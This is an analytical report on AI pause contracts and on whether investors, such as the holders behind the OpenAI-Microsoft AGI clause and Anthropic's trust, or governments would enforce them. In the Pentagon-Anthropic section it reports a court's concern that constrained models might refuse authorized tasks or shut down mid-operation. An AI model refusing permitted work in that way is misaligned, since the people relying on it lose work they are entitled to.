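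Treaties usually let a country leave without the other parties' consent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 for an unlimited period, but in February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice, citing Russian violations, and it left in August without a vote in Congress. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could use sanctions or, as a last resort, force against a former member that tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that exit is difficult to deter. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite United Nations sanctions.

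| Way out | Whose consent it takes | Delay | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private release from a pause contract | Developer and holder | As little as a day | Possibly nothing |
| Repeal of the ban on low-yield weapons research | House, Senate and president | About nine months | The request, the debate and the votes |
| Waiver under the Jerusalem Embassy Act | President | Only the time to report to Congress | The waiver and its stated reason |
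| US withdrawal from the 1987 missile treaty | President | Six months | The notice and its stated reason |

Repeal is clearly harder than a private release, but a waiver takes fewer consents than either. Years of publicity did not stop presidents from waiving the embassy penalty. A president would be most tempted to use a broad national-security waiver in an AI statute when China was close behind, which is when race pressure is already strongest. Congress could limit the damage by making any waiver apply to all developers and expire after thirty days unless Congress passed a law extending it.

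Officials can also leave a statute unenforced, much as a friendly holder might ignore a breach. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can overcome that presumption with clear instructions, so a statute meant to hold a pause should require the agency to act when a developer breaks the pause.

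A statute is hard to repeal because many parties must agree, and it is slow to pass for the same reason. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 to require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, as Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version has no such provision. Negotiators from the two chambers began work on July 30 but had not agreed by December 3. The bill dies if they do not finish by January 5. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would still need the president's signature.

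A contract can take effect while legislators are still debating, so the practical course is to sign one that lasts until a law replaces it. If any new AI law could end the contract, a government that wanted development to resume could pass a weak law to end it. The contract should therefore end only when an independent adjudicator finds that the new law is at least as strict and no easier to exit.

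## Do investors enforce limits on the companies they finance?

An investor could hold a pause contract by making the pause a condition of its funding. No AI investor has publicly done so, but investors have agreed to other limits, some of which later became costly to keep. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the best-known limit in AI several times before dropping it. Thousands of bank loan contracts also provide evidence on whether lenders enforce limits.

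### How OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under a clause in the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements.

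The charter's definition is too vague to decide when a company loses rights worth billions of dollars. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a different definition the year before. AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive, about $100 billion. Microsoft would then keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay those investors everything they were owed, so the limit would cost it much less.

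In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But the new agreement also extended Microsoft's license for models and products to 2032 and included models developed after AGI. This removed the most valuable part of the original limit before OpenAI had declared AGI.

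On February 27, 2026, a joint statement said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. This inference is strong because the license and the payments both now have fixed end dates.

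Only OpenAI and Microsoft had to consent, and both gained from the change. An AGI declaration can no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, and the cap limits what it owes. OpenAI's nonprofit parent had a say only because it controls one of the two parties. The expert panel had no power to stop the companies from abolishing its job. The public had no vote either, although OpenAI's charter says AGI should benefit all of humanity.

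The clause limited Microsoft's rights as an investor, and OpenAI was the one that could enforce it. OpenAI could have kept training after reaching AGI, so the clause was not a pause. The episode shows two companies trading away a limit that depended on AI progress before anyone had publicly triggered it, but it doesn't show an investor releasing a developer. The companies had an ordinary commercial reason, since neither could plan around a date that nobody could predict. A pause that depended on a vague test would give a developer and its investor the same reason to cancel it.

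### Who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's investors accepted a limit on their power to choose the company's directors. In 2023 Anthropic issued a special class of shares, Class T, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the shares would let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its aim is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

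The original documents allowed changes to the trust in three ways:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Morley and colleagues call the stockholder supermajority a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment, and that experiments like it rarely go right on the first try. The required supermajority would rise over time because the company would have less need to adjust the trust as the stakes grew. Anthropic did not publish the percentages, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, raised the possibility that stockholders could easily override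 the trustees.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, supplied some of the numbers from a document held by the state of Delaware. Changing the trust's powers in the certificate required one of two votes, and both became harder to win in November 2025.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all needed | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
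| A single vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |

At least 75% of the board also had to approve. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three that the trust elects. This rule protects the certificate well against investors acting alone, but the trust also depends on a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined a newer certificate and found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Any way of doing so therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

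According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, but the public cannot. The AI Lab Watch post first treated the stockholders' right as a possible loophole. An independent person later told its author that this right is normal under Delaware law and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules, though the author had not verified this.

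Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, and the company announced the closing of the offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four directors and shareholders elect three in a general vote. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of that general vote, so the founders can fill all three seats. Holders of ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold Class N shares and have no vote on general matters.

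If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is weaker in practice than it appears, because the trustees need someone else's approval to fill one of the four. They have also been slow to use their power. A director they had elected resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break most ties.

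Sources disagree about whether the founders and employees can now overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can if they act together, while Zinner stresses that the offering left the trust's board majority in place. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows that they cannot outvote the trust when it chooses its directors. The trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the founders' 50.1% vote does not cover those directors. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which can vote "only on certain limited matters".

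Mowshowitz may still be right about changes to the trust itself. Several weeks before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes them as votes on "specified protections". The offering replaced the preferred shares whose votes the old formula counted, so the formula had to change. Anyone relying on the trust would be safer assuming that the founders and employees together could amend it, even though they cannot choose its directors.

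That would let people who gain when development resumes remove the limit. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so a researcher who left for a rival in protest would also lose this vote.

Even with its full powers, the trust could not order a pause. Popular AI notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they would have to elect directors willing to impose one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause with the board's unanimous approval. Stockholders are not known to have used the failsafe, so the trust is evidence of what limit investors will accept at the start, but not of what they would do if that limit blocked something valuable.

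### How lenders treat broken covenants

Loans provide much better evidence of what happens when a limit binds. A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement, such as keeping debt below four times yearly earnings or spending no more than a set amount on new equipment. A borrower that breaks one is usually in default even if it has made every payment, and the lender can demand its money back. The lender can also waive the breach or agree to new terms.

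Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, tracked 1,000 loan agreements between financial institutions and US public companies, using the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The parties renegotiated over 90% of the long-term loans before they were due to end, usually early in the life of the loan. They made large changes to the amount, length and interest rate.

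The main triggers for these changes were new information about the borrower's credit, collateral and investment opportunities, and shifts in credit and stock markets. Default or financial distress was rarely the cause. Many changes therefore helped a healthy company borrow more or pay less. The 90% figure shows that the terms of most long-term loans change before the loan ends, not how often lenders forgive broken promises. In a later study, Roberts (2015) found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about once every nine months.

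*Debt Covenant Renegotiations and Creditor Control Rights* (Denis and Wang, 2014) is closer to the problem of a pause. Denis and Wang studied private loans renegotiated from 1996 to 2011 and found that parties often changed covenants that the borrower had not broken. Most of these changes loosened the limits, by large amounts. A borrower that expects to hit a limit asks its lender to loosen it, and the lender often agrees. The new limits still strongly influenced how much borrowers invested and borrowed afterward.

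Lenders are tougher once a borrower has broken a covenant. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) examined the filings of all US nonfinancial public companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, 10% to 20% of them reported a violation. Right after a violation, companies spent less on acquisitions and equipment, carried less debt, paid less to shareholders, and replaced their chief executives more often. Their amended loans contained stronger restrictions. Other research, such as Beneish and Press (1993), found that lenders also charged higher interest.

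Some of these restrictions resemble a pause. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) found that 32% of the loan agreements in their sample explicitly limited the borrower's capital spending, and that companies under such limits invested less. Lenders were more likely to impose these limits when a borrower's credit got worse.

Lenders therefore enforce limits on the companies they finance, but seldom by insisting on the original terms. They use a breach to bargain for whatever best protects their loan, such as a fee, more collateral or a tighter limit on spending. When a limit no longer protects the loan, they waive it, either in return for payment or for nothing.

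### Why a shareholder would release a pause that a lender would keep

Lenders bear much of the loss if a risky project fails but receive only their interest if it succeeds. Shareholders keep the rest of the gain and can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a paused developer is worth $100 billion and owes $40 billion, which leaves $60 billion for shareholders. If it resumes, it has an even chance of being worth $170 billion or only $20 billion. The average results, in billions of dollars and ignoring interest, are:

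| | Value if paused | Average value if resumed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Shareholders | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Both together | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The shareholders would release the developer even though resuming lowers its total value. The lenders would refuse, and the shareholders don't gain enough to compensate them. If a success were instead worth $190 billion, the shareholders would gain $15 billion on average and could buy the lenders' consent for anything above $10 billion. A lender is therefore a better holder than a shareholder, but only while the lender's expected loss is larger than everyone else's gain.

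Most of the money behind AI developers comes from investors with other reasons to want faster progress. Seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately alongside the November offering, and Zinner reports that five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. A pause that delayed deployment or cut revenue could hold up these payments. The disclosed conditions therefore reward growth, though Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

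Broadcom now has all three interests. It supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, and bought about $1 billion of stock on November 20. As a lender, it has set the price of a breach in advance. The notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued in what the agreement calls a Breach Period. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate adds $400 million in the first year. As a lender, Broadcom might welcome a pause that made Anthropic safer, but it would also sell less equipment.

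A pause would also put financial pressure on the developer. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. If those payments are spread evenly, about $35 billion would come due during a six-month pause. Investors could reasonably worry about being repaid, and a release might then look prudent even to a cautious lender.

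### What loan waivers imply for a pause

Lenders often set loan covenants tightly so that a breach gives early warning of trouble, then relax them if the borrower turns out to be sound. Both sides benefit, because the lender learns about the borrower's condition and the borrower keeps a good project. A high rate of waivers therefore does not mean that covenants fail. Nini, Smith and Sufi found that companies' operating results and share prices improved after a violation, which suggests that lenders generally used their power well.

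Those measures leave out people who have no contract with the company. In the running example, a release that did $50 billion of harm to the public would still leave the developer and the holder $8 billion better off, and it would count as a success in a study of only those two parties. Anthropic gave a similar reason for creating the trust. The more harm a company does to outsiders, the less Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to serve them.

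Loan data could overstate how often investors would release a company from a pause. A company may break a loan covenant because of one bad quarter, whereas a well-designed pause starts only when a test indicates serious danger. An investor that allowed a dangerous model could also face public anger, which banks don't face when they relax a debt ratio.

An investor has less reason to enforce an AI pause than a bank has to enforce a loan covenant. A bank that waives a covenant puts its own loan at risk, and banks have reduced their borrowers' investment when they feared for their own money. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the investor. None of the studies reviewed here shows investors enforcing a limit mainly to protect other people, as a pause contract would require.

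### Data that would show how investors treat a pause

Researchers would need the contracts, including side letters, that let an AI investor stop or slow development for safety reasons. They would also need a record of each time a developer asked for relief from those terms, what the investor decided, and what it received in return. The record should include refused requests and ignored breaches, since parties often announce amendments but have no reason to publicize those. It should also show how close the nearest rival was at the time. If investors release developers mainly when a rival is close, race pressure is the likely cause. If they do so mainly after safeguards have improved, the contracts may be working as intended.

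A small number of cases would not be enough to establish how often investors refuse. If they granted all of the first 20 requests, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If they granted all of the first 60, the upper limit would fall to about 5%.

Loans that charge more interest when a borrower misses an environmental target could provide evidence sooner. Missing such a target mainly harms outsiders, while breaking a debt limit mainly endangers the lender. If the same banks waived environmental terms more readily than debt limits, or for less money, that would be good evidence that investors protect outsiders less than they protect themselves.

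Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, stock prices could help measure the holder's gain, G. If news that a pause would end early raised the price by 3%, an investor with a $10 billion stake would gain $300 million. The news would have to concern the pause alone, so the price change after November 30 can't simply be attributed to the training delay, which Anthropic announced that day together with several other measures. A price rise would show only what shareholders gain from a release. If an investor refused a release despite that gain, it would be the first direct evidence that investors can be trusted to hold a pause.

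## Do governments enforce limits when security or growth is at stake?

A government answers to many of the people a dangerous model would harm, so it has a reason to protect them that an investor lacks. But it also buys AI for its armed forces, depends on economic growth and competes with other states. How well it would serve as the holder of a pause contract depends on whether it would still want the pause when those interests were at stake. If it might not, it would have to bind itself in advance.

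### The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits

In early 2026 the US government tried to make the AI developer Anthropic give up limits it wanted to keep on the use of its model, Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Claude's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, and the two sides agree on most of it.

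In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, because it didn't believe Claude was safe for either purpose. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and stop the department's partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Hegseth called the company's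 concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

Amodei refused. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that figure. But on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

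Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Effect | Blocks the ban across government and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defense work |
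| Next step | The government's appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The administration's only written justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

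The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave much more weight to the department's judgment. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorized. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It described Anthropic's possible loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and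 was unwilling to manage military purchasing during an active conflict.

Neither case had ended by late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

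The dispute over Anthropic's limits shows that this administration will use severe pressure to remove a private limit it thinks endangers security. It isn't an example of a government releasing a company from a promise, because Anthropic's limits restricted what the government could do with Claude, whereas a pause restricts the developer. Still, if a pause delayed a model the military wanted, G would probably be positive.

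The government could put the same pressure on an outsider with a veto. Refusing to consent cost the threatened outsider in the earlier example $5 billion, roughly the loss Anthropic faced. A government might also try to use the Defense Production Act to order a paused developer back to work. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use that law, so the dispute did not test how far that power extends.

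### How governments responded to calls for a slowdown

When the leaders of the largest US developers endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, the White House did not offer to enforce one. David Sacks and other senior officials dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Olson reports that Sacks had also repeatedly argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Trump's main public step that month was the voluntary White House accord.

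Sacks has a point about incentives, since a pause on all frontier training would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began. But this also gives an official who believes it a respectable reason to release a developer from the pause early, even if the official's real motive is competition with China.

The same administration had restricted frontier models a few months earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. These measures cost two leading American companies sales in the middle of a race, so the US government does not always prefer speed.

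The restrictions were still very different from a pause contract. They limited who could use finished models and did not stop training. Officials imposed and lifted them with few published rules, and Anthropic's models were available again within weeks. Together with the Pentagon dispute, the restrictions suggest that the administration is willing to limit AI for its own security reasons but objects when a private company sets the limit. If such an administration held a pause contract, it might enforce the pause strictly for a time and then end it without warning.

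Other governments asked for more control late in the year. On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office published a speech by Andy Burnham, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Earlier that month, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reported that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, and that neither the United States nor China signed.

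The strongest developers are American and Chinese, so Britain, France or Canada would lose less from a pause. That makes these countries more plausible holders than the United States, although none has yet enforced a pause against a major developer when doing so would have seriously harmed its own interests.

### What happened to infrastructure contracts in Latin America

Governments have a much longer record with concessions, which are contracts that let a private company run a public service, such as a water system or a toll road, for a set number of years. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (J. Luis Guasch, 2004) studies more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded from 1985 to 2000.

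The parties renegotiated 30% of these contracts, including about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation. Without telecommunications, where companies rarely renegotiated, the overall rate is almost 42%. Concessions often run for decades, but renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, and 1.6 years in water.

The operator requested the renegotiation in 61% of cases, the government in 26%, and both in the rest. The new terms usually favored operators. Prices to customers rose in 62% of the renegotiations and fell in 19%. Operators' investment obligations shrank in 62%, and some were postponed in 69%. Guasch found that many operators had won their contracts with unrealistically low bids, then asked for better terms once they had no competitors.

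Some of these changes were reasonable responses to events such as a currency collapse, which the contracts had not covered. A government also has little choice when the only company supplying a city's water threatens to stop. But the results show that governments often agree to changes that leave the public paying more for less, and that this can happen early in a contract. A pause contract might be in force for years before its trigger occurs, which would give the government time to weaken it before it stopped any training.

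### Why Spain and Portugal paid no fine

The European Union has tried to make its penalties hard to waive. Its members promise to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. In 2011, after several of them had broken the promise without penalty, the EU adopted rules to make fines for euro countries almost automatic:

1. The EU's finance ministers find that a country has not taken effective action to reduce its deficit.
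2. Within 20 days, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends a fine of 0.2% of national income.
3. The fine takes effect unless a large majority of the governments votes against it within ten days.

The one exception was that the Commission could recommend a smaller fine, or none, because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country.

On July 12, 2016, EU finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. In 2015, Spain's deficit had been about 5% of national income and Portugal's 4.4%. The full fines would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both countries submitted their reasons for seeking leniency, and on July 27 the European Commission recommended fines of zero, citing their economic difficulties and reforms. The ministers accepted this in August.

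The EU had many of the features that should make a holder enforce limits firmly, including a separate enforcement body, 28 member governments and a voting rule that favored punishment, but the exception made them all ineffective. Many governments also had reason to be lenient, since they might need the same favor later. In May 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told a journalist that France had received extra time to reduce its deficit "because it is France".

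One defense of the decision is that Spain and Portugal still had to reduce their deficits, and a fine would have made those deficits slightly larger. The EU gave both countries new deadlines, and Portugal brought its deficit below 3% that year and Spain did so in 2018. This defense would not work for a pause, because a developer that complies late can't take back a dangerous model that people have already copied.

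### Whether a government can bind itself by contract

If a government might want to end the pause, the parties could have it promise not to. English and American courts allow governments to make binding contracts but are reluctant to let those contracts control future policy.

The classic English case began during the First World War. The Swedish owners of a steamship, the *Amphitrite*, feared that Britain would detain her if she entered a British port. British officials in Stockholm promised that she could leave again if at least 60% of her cargo was approved goods. She arrived with such a cargo, but the authorities refused to let her leave. The owners sold the ship and sued for their losses. In 1921 Mr. Justice Rowlatt dismissed the claim, writing that "it is not competent for the Government to fetter its future executive action".

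The owners therefore received neither what they were promised nor compensation. Rowlatt accepted that a government can bind itself in a commercial contract, and later judges have doubted how far the ruling extends. But a promise to keep AI development paused for public safety looks more like the promise about the ship than a commercial contract such as an order for coal, so a developer or an ally relying on a British promise would face a real risk of getting nothing.

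American law gives the injured party a better chance of being paid. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting entry called supervisory goodwill toward their legally required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted that practice. This left many of the institutions with too little capital, and regulators seized some of them. Three institutions sued, and in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The new law stayed in force. One of the three, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million, a judgment an appeals court upheld in 2004.

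One of the two doctrines the government had relied on was the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts will not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power, such as the power to change the law, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality of the court, thought the doctrine did not apply because the institutions wanted money for the effects of the new law, not an exemption from it. A promise to bear the cost of a change in the law, he wrote, "does not strip the Government of its legislative sovereignty". Three other justices thought the doctrine did apply but found the government's promise clear enough to satisfy it.

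The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government from paying damages when a "public and general" act interferes with one of its own contracts. In a 1925 case, a man named Horowitz had bought silk from the Army, but the government, which then ran the railroads, stopped all freight shipments of silk before he received it. The price fell, and he recovered nothing because the ban applied to everyone. In *Winstar*, Souter rejected this defense because a substantial effect of the 1989 law was to free the government from its own promises.

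These rules would protect a pause only weakly. If Congress passed a law ending every AI pause, public and private, the government could argue that the law was a public and general act, like the ban on silk shipments, and might owe nothing. It would have a harder time making that argument if it released one developer from one contract.

A bigger problem is that a developer that wants to resume would have no reason to sue, because it loses nothing when the government breaks a promise to keep it paused. The institutions in *Winstar*, by contrast, wanted the government to keep its word. Damages would matter only if the government owed them to someone who wanted the pause to continue. If it had promised to pay an ally $20 billion for any early release, the government's $2 billion gain in the running example would become an $18 billion loss, which the developer's $6 billion could not cover.

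US officials probably couldn't promise that payment on their own. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so Congress would have to approve the payment in advance. The official who later released the developer might also care little about the cost, since taxpayers would bear it.

### Why OpenAI's defense contract may not freeze the law

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic peaked. The wording OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI said publicly that the contract referred to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits.

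Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the contract's published wording does not freeze the law. Courts normally judge an act by the law in force when it takes place, not when the parties signed. The contract mentions a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but only to describe what the directive requires. Nothing in the published text makes following the 2023 version a contractual promise. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom they quote, points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time.

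Howard and Versweyveld note that contracts can include a freezing clause, which expressly applies the law as it stood on the date of signing. Some international investment agreements have one, but experts they consulted could not recall seeing one in US government procurement. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce such a clause against the United States, partly because a federal appeals court held in 2008 that the sovereign acts doctrine is "inherent in every government contract".

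They are more convincing about the wording than about the government's inability to bind itself. One of their main cases is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). The railroad had given a couple free travel for life to settle an injury claim, and 35 years later Congress banned free passes. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the deal because the railroad could no longer legally perform it. But a new law that merely permitted wider use of autonomous weapons would not stop the Pentagon from keeping a stricter promise. A contract can forbid something the law allows, as Anthropic's terms did.

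In 2026, the Pentagon signed a contract whose limits appear to change with the law and its own policies, and it blacklisted a developer that insisted on fixed limits. A government holder might likewise prefer a pause that lasts until the developer meets "applicable federal safety standards". It could then end the pause by weakening those standards, without a waiver or an amendment signed by the developer. To prevent this, the contract should set out the tests in full and provide that later changes in government policy do not alter them. If Congress made the pause illegal, *Mottley* suggests that no wording would keep it enforceable.

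### What would make a government a firmer holder

The concession data support putting a separate agency in charge of the pause. Guasch found that the parties renegotiated 17% of concessions that had a regulatory body and 61% of those that didn't. Part of this gap may reflect the kind of service. In a narrower study of 307 water and transport concessions, Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008) still found that having a regulator when the government awarded the contract made renegotiation less likely.

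In Japan, a nuclear regulator enforced a safety limit even though growth was at stake. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose commissioners need parliament's approval. The government later pushed to restart reactors to reduce fuel imports. But in November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first rejection under the new safety rules.

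Requiring a second government's consent can also delay the lifting of a limit. Japan's nuclear regulator lifted its ban on operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in December 2023, but by custom the plant's owner also needed the regional governor's consent, which came almost two years later. The governor answered to people who lived near the reactors, whereas the EU's finance ministers had reasons to excuse one another. Adding a government therefore helps most when it would suffer from an accident and gain little from resuming. However, neither Japanese decision involved a race, because idle reactors cost electricity customers money but gave no rival country a lasting lead.

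An American agency might find independence harder to keep. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law creating it allowed dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty. Whatever its legal status, an agency that supervises an AI developer shouldn't also be its customer. The Pentagon had a direct reason to object to limits because it wanted to use Claude, which wouldn't be true of a body that only tests models.

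Requiring the legislature's consent would protect the pause against a president acting alone, since repeal is slower and more public than a waiver. Guasch found that 17% of concessions were renegotiated where a statute set the regulatory rules, 28% where a decree did, and 40% where only the contract did. Congress may also want to restrain the executive. In the summer of 2026, a defense bill included language against designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026). But Congress itself broke the regulators' promises in *Winstar*, so a legislature is a weaker safeguard when its members share the president's fear of a rival.

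The restrictions of mid-2026 offer an early test of these features. Government records could show whether officials let Anthropic restore access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its safeguards had improved, or because they were worried about losing sales or falling behind China.

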